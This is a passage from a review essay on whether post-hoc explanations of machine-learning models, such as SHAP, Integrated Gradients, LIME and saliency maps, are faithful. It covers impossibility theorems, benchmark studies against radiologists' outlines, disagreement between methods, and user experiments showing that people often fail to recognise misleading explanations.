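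These negative results depend on a strict standard, which credits an explanation only for what it rules out with certainty. If an anchor is right for 95% of the people in its region, a randomly chosen person there has a 95% chance of getting the stated result. Most users would find that helpful, but the anchor counts as uninformative for deep trees because any particular person could be an exception. By the same standard, a hospital that tested a model on 10,000 patients would have learned nothing about the next one. Statisticians handle this by drawing random samples and accepting conclusions that hold with high probability. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their theory to future research, so it is still an open question how much a large collection of explanations can show with high probability.

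The auditing theorem does allow for probability, and even then the auditor may need an enormous sample. But the theorem is about a different task, checking whether a distrusted provider's explanations are true.

### What the sign of a score means

A doctor who sees a positive score for glucose may infer that lowering the patient's glucose would lower the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inference can be no better than a guess. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Second, if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from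 a reference input to the actual one.

In a model with a single feature, if a patient's risk score is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the feature's SHAP score has to be +0.1, whether a small increase in the feature would raise the risk or lower it. The SHAP score compares the patient with the population, so a doctor can't learn from it what a small change would do to this patient's risk.

By the theorem, no test based on such scores can reliably distinguish the two situations across all the models that might be in use. A test that correctly detects a falling risk more often also raises more false alarms, just as guessing would. The proof requires some of the reference data to lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and a class of models flexible enough to bend, which includes ordinary neural networks. The scores can also mislead for much simpler models. For one family of simple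 curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring such features as a group, and proves that group scores can succeed where separate ones fail.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether real models behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, then checked their inferences by running the models on altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images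 every method was near chance. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about people who look at a whole highlighted area.

### Averages that hide a feature

Researchers often treat features with a small mean absolute SHAP score as unimportant. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this score can be exactly zero for a feature that still affects the model's output for real cases. In their example, the data form a ring, and one feature's SHAP score is zero at every point on it, although the output varies with that feature.

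A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient, and the model produces the outputs below. Brackets mark combinations that no patient has.

| | Low glucose | Medium glucose | High glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| High BMI | (−3) | 0 | (3) |
| Medium BMI | 1 | (0) | −1 |
| Low BMI | (−3) | 0 | (3) |

Among patients with medium BMI, the output is 1 if glucose is low and −1 if it is high, so glucose matters. To find glucose's SHAP score for the patient with low glucose and medium BMI, we start from the average output over all patients, which is 0, and reveal the two features in both orders.

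- If glucose comes first, we hold it at "low" and draw BMI from all the patients. A quarter of them have low BMI, half medium and a quarter high, so the expected output is ¼ × (−3) + ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) = −1. Revealing glucose changed the expectation by −1.
- If BMI comes first, we hold it at "medium" and draw glucose from all the patients. The expected output is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0. Revealing glucose then takes it from 0 to 1, a change of +1.

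The two changes average to zero, and the explanation attributes the whole output to BMI. Glucose also scores zero for the other three kinds of patient. Pooling the explanations of a million patients would not help, because each would give glucose a score of zero.

The cancellation depends on the outputs of −3, which belong to combinations that no patient has. SHAP uses them because it mixes one person's glucose with another's BMI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose shuffling each column of the data table separately before calculating the scores, so that the table includes the artificial combinations too. In the example, a quarter of the rows in a large shuffled table would pair low or high glucose with low or high BMI. Glucose has a score of +2 or −2 in those rows and zero in the rest, so its mean absolute score rises from 0 to 0.5.

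If a feature's score is zero for every combination in the shuffled population, the model's output does not depend on that feature, so it can safely be dropped. The researchers also prove a bound for features whose average score is small. For a model with *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's average score after shuffling is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. A similar bound, with an additional term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP scores.

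This guarantee is limited. With 20 features and an average score of 0.0001, the bound is 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04, which allows a typical error of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound also applies to the shuffled population as a whole, and real patients may be a small and unusual part of it. A large average after shuffling doesn't prove that a feature matters for real patients either, because it may come entirely from combinations of feature values that no real patient has.

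It is unclear how often ordinary training produces a model that hides a feature in this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their examples with an optimisation program designed to find them. But a dishonest developer could do the same, and the paper notes that earlier researchers exploited SHAP's use of artificial combinations to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

A large average can mislead as well. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, if a thermometer's readings drift with room temperature, a model that predicts infection may subtract room temperature to correct them, and room temperature will then get a substantial score. The score describes the model accurately, but a researcher would be wrong to take it as a clue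 about the causes of infection.

### What running the model adds

The proofs have little bearing on someone who uses explanations to decide what to investigate next. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data. They prove their theorems only for tabular data and leave text and language models to future work. For images, the evidence here is an informal argument about locality and the experiments on single pixels.

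The limits are also weaker for anyone who can run the model freely. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs on altered images would detect more than 90% of the models that respond to the watermark, with no false alarms. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise recommend an independent auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or its training data.

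Aggregating explanations is therefore not enough by itself. The applicants who suspect the bank would gain more from testing its model than from collecting more explanations. Yadav and colleagues describe a test that uses no explanations and works for any kind of model. The auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in one feature, such as the postcode, and checks whether the decisions differ. If the postcode changes the decision in 1% of such pairs, about 300 random pairs give the auditor a 95% chance of detecting it.

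## Tests of explanation methods against known answers

The proofs show that explanations can mislead for some models, but not how well explanations work on the networks people use. Experiments can test that, but nobody knows the correct explanation of a real network's output, so researchers look for cases where they know at least part of the answer.

### Scrambling the network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a heat map (saliency map) looks the same for that network as for a trained one, it cannot be showing what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a map for a trained image classifier, then randomised the network's weights layer by layer, from output to input. After each step, they made a new map and measured its similarity to the original. In a second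 test, they compared the maps of a normal network with those of one trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

Plain gradients, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, passed the scrambling test, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using any model.

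The signs of Integrated Gradients' scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the scrambling began, but in the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several rounds. This happens because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so shapes in the picture also appear in the map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map, made from a network trained on random labels, for a legitimate one. Someone looking at a single map therefore can't tell whether it depends on what the network learned.

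Later researchers disputed what failing the test means. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores extremely well, because two maps of random noise never look alike. Plain gradients are noisy, which may have helped them pass. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the grass cannot affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the scrambling. Binder and colleagues then blurred patches of the image to test whether the output changed most where the map's scores were highest. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test.

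*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task so that more of the correct answer was known in advance. Each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and each network learned to identify only one of them, so the map should highlight that object. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to scrambling.

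Researchers still use the scrambling test but rely on it less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. If Binder and colleagues are right that a faithful method can score badly, passing may not be necessary either. A doctor can conclude from a pass only that the method's maps depend on the network to some extent, not that the map on the screen is correct.

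### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, experts can mark where the disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used such markings to test seven saliency methods on ten conditions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own, which showed how closely experts agree.

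The researchers used two scores. Overlap is the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is the proportion of X-rays in which the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the reference outline. The scores can differ sharply. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the overlap was 0.078, but the map counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. In the study's July 2022 preprint, its overlap was still about a quarter lower on average than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. Results for individual conditions varied much more.

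| Condition | Grad-CAM's overlap | Grad-CAM's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 76% below radiologists | 66% below radiologists |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.163 | 0.357 (radiologists: above 0.9) |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | significantly above radiologists | not significantly above |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 56% above radiologists | not significantly above |
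| Conditions significantly below radiologists | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The network detected support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969. AUC here is the probability that the network gives a higher score to an X-ray with a device than to one without. But the hit rate was only 0.357, so the map's highest-scoring pixel was off the device in about 64 of every 100 cases. The network had correctly detected the device in all of these X-rays, so a doctor would often have seen a correct prediction with a map that highlighted the wrong place.

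Low resolution may be part of the reason. Grad-CAM's map was a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered an area about 143 pixels square. The maps did worse on small and irregularly shaped abnormalities. High overlap is also hard to achieve, and even the radiologists' best average for any condition was only 0.720.

Saporta and colleagues, much like Ghassemi, conclude that saliency methods have helped people develop and understand models in general but are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Many large vendors of chest X-ray software nevertheless use similar methods to show doctors where an abnormality is.

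The problem persists in newer and larger networks. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five explanation methods on 11 networks, the largest with about 303 million parameters. If an outline contained 700 pixels, they calculated what share of the map's 700 highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. With random scores, that share would on average be roughly the fraction of the image inside the outline, which serves as a baseline.

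| Images | AUC of the networks | Outline's average share of the image | Average map scores, across networks and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.98–1.00 | 18.1% | 20–38% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.85–1.00 | 29.7% | 29–46% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.77–0.87 | 1.4% | 1–3% |

Many of these scores are close to the baseline, even where the network was almost perfect. The pneumothorax outlines are so small that a map slightly off target scores almost zero, so those results may make the maps look worse than they are. Outline size is a less likely reason for the low scores on the COVID-19 images, where the outlines cover almost a fifth of the picture. Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining a network on other images usually made its maps depend more on the learned weights, which improves results on the scrambling test, but didn't consistently bring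 the maps closer to the outlines.

### A bad map or a bad model

The radiologists' outlines show where the disease is, but the network may have used something else. Saporta and colleagues point out that when an explanation matches the outlines poorly, the method may be correctly showing that the network relies on something irrelevant, or it may be misrepresenting a network that relies on the disease. The method and the network may also both be at fault. Cedro and Chlebus likewise suggest that their networks may have used cues outside the outlines.

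A doctor who sees a map highlighting a patient's shoulder faces the same ambiguity. If the map is faithful, the doctor should distrust the prediction, and if it isn't, the prediction may be fine.

Another kind of test compares the map with the network and needs no outlines. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, researchers showed the network only the parts of a chest X-ray that a method ranked highest, then added more of the image and recorded how the prediction changed. A good map should restore the prediction with little of the image. Choosing the parts at random scored 0.683, and a refined version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below random choice, although its maps looked more focused to the researchers.

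The paper concludes that people should use this score with caution. That caution is reasonable, since an X-ray with most of its content missing is unlike anything the network saw in training and may produce odd outputs. But the result could equally be a reason to distrust maps that look focused. Grad-CAM was generally the best method in Saporta and colleagues' benchmark but worse than chance here, so a hospital can't ensure reliable maps just by choosing software with the "best" method.

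### When methods disagree

Without a known answer, a user can at least check whether different methods give the same explanation, but the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting against refusal. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

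The researchers then compared six methods in all 15 possible pairs. On a neural network that predicted whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On a network that classified news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages maps over noisy copies of an image) scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

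Averages can make agreement look better than it is. Krishna and colleagues measured agreement partly by the share of top features that two explanations have in common. For the data on defendants, they compared the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so the lowest possible score is 0.6. Two sets picked at random would share 5 × 5/7 ≈ 3.6 features on average, for a score of 0.71. An average agreement of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance, and the methods could still disagree about the most important feature for any particular defendant.

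Two explanations of the same prediction can disagree and both be accurate. A SHAP score and a gradient, for example, measure different things, so they can have opposite signs. Bove and colleagues note that methods can also differ because of their settings, which users may not know about. A user who does not understand these differences has no sound way to choose between the explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

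*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement would then no longer be much evidence that the explanations are right.

### Similar patients, different explanations

Explanations can also change abruptly between nearly identical cases, and sometimes they should. Suppose a risk score is the larger of two standardised measurements, glucose and BMI. One patient has a glucose of 1.01 and a BMI of 1.00, so the score is 1.01 and the gradient attributes it entirely to glucose. A second patient has a glucose of 0.99 and a BMI of 1.00, so the score is almost the same, 1.00, but the gradient attributes it entirely to BMI. Both explanations are faithful, but a doctor who saw both patients might reasonably conclude that the software was broken.

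In other cases the instability comes from the method. LIME generates its altered copies at random, so running it twice on the same patient can produce two different explanations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviewed earlier experiments and reported that input-altering methods, such as LIME and SHAP, were less consistent than gradients when the input changed slightly. The review gives no figure for how much the explanations typically changed. It also describes attacks in which researchers could alter an image's saliency map however they liked by changing the image imperceptibly. These attacks show how much a map can change, but they are weak evidence of how often it changes in ordinary use.

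### Whether an explanation can warn of its own errors

A doctor could work around unreliable explanations if some signal, such as the model's confidence, showed which ones were likely to be bad. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps overlapped more with the radiologists' outlines when the network was more confident, and suggested that the maps might be safer to use in those cases. But the rank correlation across 2,365 results was only 0.285, so confidence accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rankings. Even this correlation may partly reflect whether the diagnosis was right rather than how good the map was, because the calculation included false alarms, where there was no disease for the map to overlap with.

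Another candidate is stability. Bove and colleagues describe proposals to measure how much an explanation varies and show this to the user as a form of uncertainty. This is useful for methods that involve random sampling. If three runs of LIME give glucose scores of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2, the doctor knows not to rely on the sign. If they give +0.30, +0.31 and +0.30, the doctor knows only that random sampling has little effect on the score. An unfaithful explanation can also be extremely stable. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map even after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. And a faithful explanation can change suddenly, as in the example of the larger of two measurements.

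The blurring test can provide more direct evidence about a single case if the software lets the doctor run it. If a map highlights a tube, the doctor could blur the tube and see whether the prediction changes. A large change would suggest that the network had used the tube for this patient, although the unnatural blur itself might have caused the change. Blurring other areas of the same size would help to distinguish these two causes.

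## Experiments on whether people recognise a wrong explanation

Few doctors or loan applicants can run a blurring test, so they usually have to judge an explanation by looking at it. To find out how well people do this, researchers have shown them explanations with known errors. Some experiments measured whether people noticed the error, some whether it led them to a wrong answer, and some whether it left them unable to predict what the model would do. These outcomes can differ, because people may be misled by an error they never notice, or notice it and still answer correctly.

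### Heat maps that miss their target

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most tightly controlled of these experiments. It tested whether people could predict an AI system's decisions from heat maps, a task called forward simulation. The 200 online participants all had at least a bachelor's degree.

Each item was a wavy line of 200 points. The researchers started with a random wobble and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points long, at a random place. Because the wobble already had peaks and valleys of similar size, participants needed the heat map to find the added one. A correct map showed the location of the added peak or valley but not its class, so participants had to look at the line under the highlight and work out the rule for themselves.

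The researchers used a rule they had written instead of a real model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like and could make it worse by shifting the highlight sideways. At 70% correctness, 21 of the 30 highlighted points were on the decisive peak or valley and 9 were beside it. Each participant saw maps at only one level of correctness. They predicted the class in 20 training trials, learning the system's answer after each prediction, and then in 20 test trials without feedback. Someone who guessed would be right about half the time.

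| Correctness of the heat maps | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who named the right rule | Participants who agreed that they understood how the AI worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with maps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% correct and fully correct maps was inconclusive, since the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a slight gain.

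When the maps were less than 70% correct, people's accuracy hardly fell any more, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of another 10 points or more. They take this to suggest a threshold between 70% and 100%. But people with maps that were 70% correct were already close to guessing, and losing another 10 points would have made them worse than a coin toss. The lack of a further drop therefore mainly shows that most people had already stopped getting much from the maps, not that they tolerated the extra error.

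Individual scores were more divided than the averages suggest. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Nobody reached 16 with maps that were 70% or 55% correct. Even with fully correct maps, 28 of the 51 participants scored below 16, so a faithful explanation was not enough for most of them.

Making good predictions didn't always mean understanding the rule. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 named the rule, 9 described a wrong pattern, and 2 reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest that some may have learned how to use the highlight without forming an accurate idea of what the AI was doing. Others may have been unable to put what they had learned into words, because a squiggle is hard to describe.

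The experiment measured how well participants understood the model and did not ask them whether their heat map was wrong, so the evidence on whether they noticed is indirect and comes from their ratings of the explanations. In the group with the worst maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than chance. With fully correct maps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). With flawed maps, the correlations were mostly near zero, even at 85% correctness, where some people still predicted well. A feeling of understanding was therefore informative only when the explanation was faithful, and users who already know that an explanation is faithful have less need to rely on that feeling.

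Every group saw some kind of heat map, so the results can't show whether a bad map is worse than none. The task was also abstract by design, so participants had no expectations about what a random wobble should look like, unlike a radiologist, who knows what a lung should look like.

### Whether ratings predict understanding

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had already tested ratings with real models. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each worked with one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME, Anchors and a composite of several methods, and some returned to try a second.

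In one test, the students saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. If people can recognise a good explanation, higher ratings should go with better predictions.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations went with greater accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for personal records was almost the same. They point out that this does not prove there is no relationship. The study was too small to rule out an increase of 5 percentage points for each extra point on the scale, which would mean about 20 points more accuracy for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 2.

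Students gave the composite explanations some of the highest ratings, but these explanations did not clearly improve predictions for either kind of data. LIME improved predictions for personal records by about 11 points, and it was the only method that clearly helped with one kind of data across both of the study's tests.

In one example, a model rated a film review's sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and LIME listed five words with tiny weights. When the researchers replaced three of those words, the output flipped to negative, which the weights gave no reason to expect. After students had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct, about as many as guessing would produce.

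### Wrong reasons for right answers

Other researchers have paired correct AI answers with deliberately wrong reasons. These reasons are wrong about the subject, such as a bird or the features of a building, which is different from being unfaithful to the model. People can therefore catch the errors by knowing about birds or buildings, without being able to tell what the model did.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify birds with AI support. According to Baer and colleagues, wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially those without expertise.

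Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, applied the idea to architecture. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Participants classified 12 buildings with one of four kinds of support, then 6 more without any. The AI's answers were always correct. A language model wrote the explanations, and for one group the researchers instructed it to give reasons that did not fit the answer.

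| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

With support, people who saw wrong explanations did significantly worse than people who saw correct ones. Since the AI was always right, every mistake was a rejection of a correct answer. This happened in 14% of cases with wrong explanations and 7.5% with correct ones. Some participants may have sensed a problem with the explanation and wrongly concluded that the answer was incorrect.

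Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impaired what people learned, which they call a misinformation effect. The later test supports this only weakly, and its scores are better evidence that correct explanations help than that wrong ones harm. The gap of about nine points between wrong and correct explanations was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the gap of two points between wrong explanations and no explanation could easily be chance.

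The participants' own descriptions of the three styles are stronger evidence of harm. A language model graded the descriptions for accuracy, and people who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the AI's answers, a statistically significant difference. The wrong explanations seem to have given some people false ideas about architecture, even though this group classified new buildings about as well as the group that had seen only the answers.

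These participants were also not asked whether they had noticed the errors. They could at any time open a sheet describing the three styles and check the AI's reasons against it. But average trust in the AI was 47.1% with wrong explanations and 48.8% with correct ones, so most people probably did not realise how bad the reasons were.

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 puzzles, each with an answer and an explanation from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen of the answers were right, and six of these came with misleading explanations. One puzzle asked for the odd one out in a list that contained the word "flowers" and the names of several flowers. The chatbot correctly picked "flowers", but said the other words were colours.

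The students were much less accurate when a correct answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a sound one. The two conditions used different puzzles, which could have distorted the comparison, but Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were, if anything, easier.

The students were not significantly less confident in their answers to these puzzles, and Cabitza and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading. They may be right, but a study with 22 people could easily miss a moderate drop in confidence. Confidence in an answer is also a poor measure of whether someone noticed a bad explanation. A student who spotted the nonsense about colours and rejected the chatbot's answer too might be quite sure of their own, wrong answer.

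Two earlier experiments cited by Cabitza and colleagues come closer to measuring whether people notice a wrong explanation. In one, explanations that had the form of a justification but contained no relevant information earned about as much trust as real ones. In the other, users were in a worse mood and rated the system's support lower when explanations contradicted its decisions. People may therefore react when an explanation openly contradicts a decision but fail to notice when it gives no real reason. That would give them little protection against misleading post-hoc explanations. SHAP scores, for example, always add up to the right total, so they look consistent with the prediction whether or not they show how the model works.

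### Conclusions that an explanation cannot support

People can also read too much into an explanation that contains no error. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three explanations for one applicant: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a set of curves. Each curve showed how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

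The participants generally understood what each explanation stated directly, but when a question went beyond that, they rarely said they could not tell. Four of the nine used the SHAP scores to infer how changing a feature would affect the result, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved can be no better than a guess. Seven assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score.

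All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve. This fails for patient C in the first section, whose curve would be steeper for glucose than for BMI because glucose has the larger weight, even though glucose contributed nothing to the patient's score. All nine also assumed that the trends in this applicant's curves would hold for other applicants, and so treated a local explanation as a global one.

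To test whether more explanations would correct these mistakes, Xuan and colleagues first showed the participants all three explanations side by side, which together contained the answers to all the questions. Many participants picked a favourite explanation and used it for every question. One had wrongly inferred the ranking of the features from the curves and took the SHAP scores' apparent agreement as proof that the curves could be read that way. Another did not understand the SHAP scores, so ignored them and relied on the curves. Xuan and colleagues describe this selective use of agreement as consistent with confirmation bias.

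A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. It gave people the right information but did not explain why their earlier reading was wrong. After reading about the SHAP scores, one participant still insisted on getting the ranking from the curves.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first explains why the current explanation cannot answer the question and then provides one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or curves. Some people received only the explanation and a short note about it. Others could also question a chatbot about two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

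| Support before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP scores | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits and gave a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The improvement was large, and people choosing "cannot tell" more often does not fully explain it. For SHAP scores, accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% with the short note to 80.4% with the full chatbot. People who had used the full chatbot still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions a few minutes later. The experiment had no group that received additional explanations without the warning about limits, so the evidence that more explanations alone don't help comes from the nine interviews.

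This result supports Cinà and colleagues' view that training can reduce misinterpretation. But people learned a rule about a type of explanation, for example that a steep curve does not mean the feature is important. The rule holds for every applicant, so it does not help people decide whether the SHAP scores for one particular applicant are accurate.

### Expertise and prior belief

People who knew more about the subject generally coped better with wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found this for birds. Among Cabitza and colleagues' students, misleading explanations hurt the weakest quarter more than the strongest, although the researchers formed these groups from the same accuracy scores they then compared. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people a classifier's labels for handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations.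 People's understanding of the explanations, including how correct and helpful they thought them, differed greatly between familiar digits and digits from the Indian script Kannada.

Experts can check an AI's reasons against their own way of reaching the answer, but this doesn't always make them more critical of the AI. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten hospital doctors predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be admitted, each with three kinds of explanation. Half of the predictions were wrong, meaning that they differed from the hospital's decision at the time. The doctors agreed with 86% of all the predictions, so even if they accepted every correct one, they also accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Many of the wrong predictions seem to have concerned borderline cases, however. More experienced doctors tended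 to agree more often, but ten people are too few to establish a trend.

An emergency doctor and an infectious disease doctor rated the explanations for each patient. If such ratings reflected the quality of an explanation, the two doctors should have tended to agree. None of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement, for any of the three methods, on how understandable the explanations were or how much they helped with the decision. While thinking aloud during the task, one emergency doctor praised explanations in the form of decision trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. That resemblance is a good reason to like the format, but it doesn't show whether the tree matches the model.

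Interviews with intensive-care staff suggest that clinicians commonly judge an explanation by how well it fits their own view. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about software that warns of a patient's decline up to eight hours ahead. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust in such a tool to how well it matched their own thinking. A senior doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Ghassemi and colleagues had warned about this habit, but it was not universal. Four participants valued plausible explanations that could either reinforce or challenge their view, and one of them, another senior doctor, said a plausible explanation would be a reason to think again.

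Rahman and colleagues also showed the participants two explanations, from different methods, for the same alert. For one patient, the main factor in the first explanation was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second explanation did not mention that sign. The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and then examine the patient.

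This is sensible practice, and it limits the harm a bad explanation can do. It also means that these clinicians did not rely on the explanation to decide whether the alert was correct. The alert was correct in both of the study's scenarios, so we can't tell from the interviews how the clinicians would have judged a persuasive explanation for a false alarm. On a ward, they would have to judge the explanation before anyone knew whether the alert was correct.

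## Experiments on whether explanations improve single decisions

People who cannot tell a sound explanation from a faulty one might still make better decisions with explanations than without. To test this, researchers show one group a model's predictions alone and another group the same predictions with explanations, then compare how often each group decides correctly. The results are easy to misread because accuracy can rise even if the explanations don't indicate which predictions are right.

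Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users who see only its answers accept 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Explanations make the model more persuasive, so users who see them accept 85% of each. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
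| Wrong answers rejected | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 62 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Share of the model's errors caught | 30% | 15% |

Users' accuracy rises by nine points, but they catch half as many errors. Anything else that made people accept more answers, such as a more confident tone, would have raised accuracy just as much, and users who accepted every answer would have scored 80%. The gain also depends on the model usually being right. If a hospital used the model on a different population, where it was right only 40% of the time, the same rise in acceptance would lower users' accuracy from 46% to 43%.

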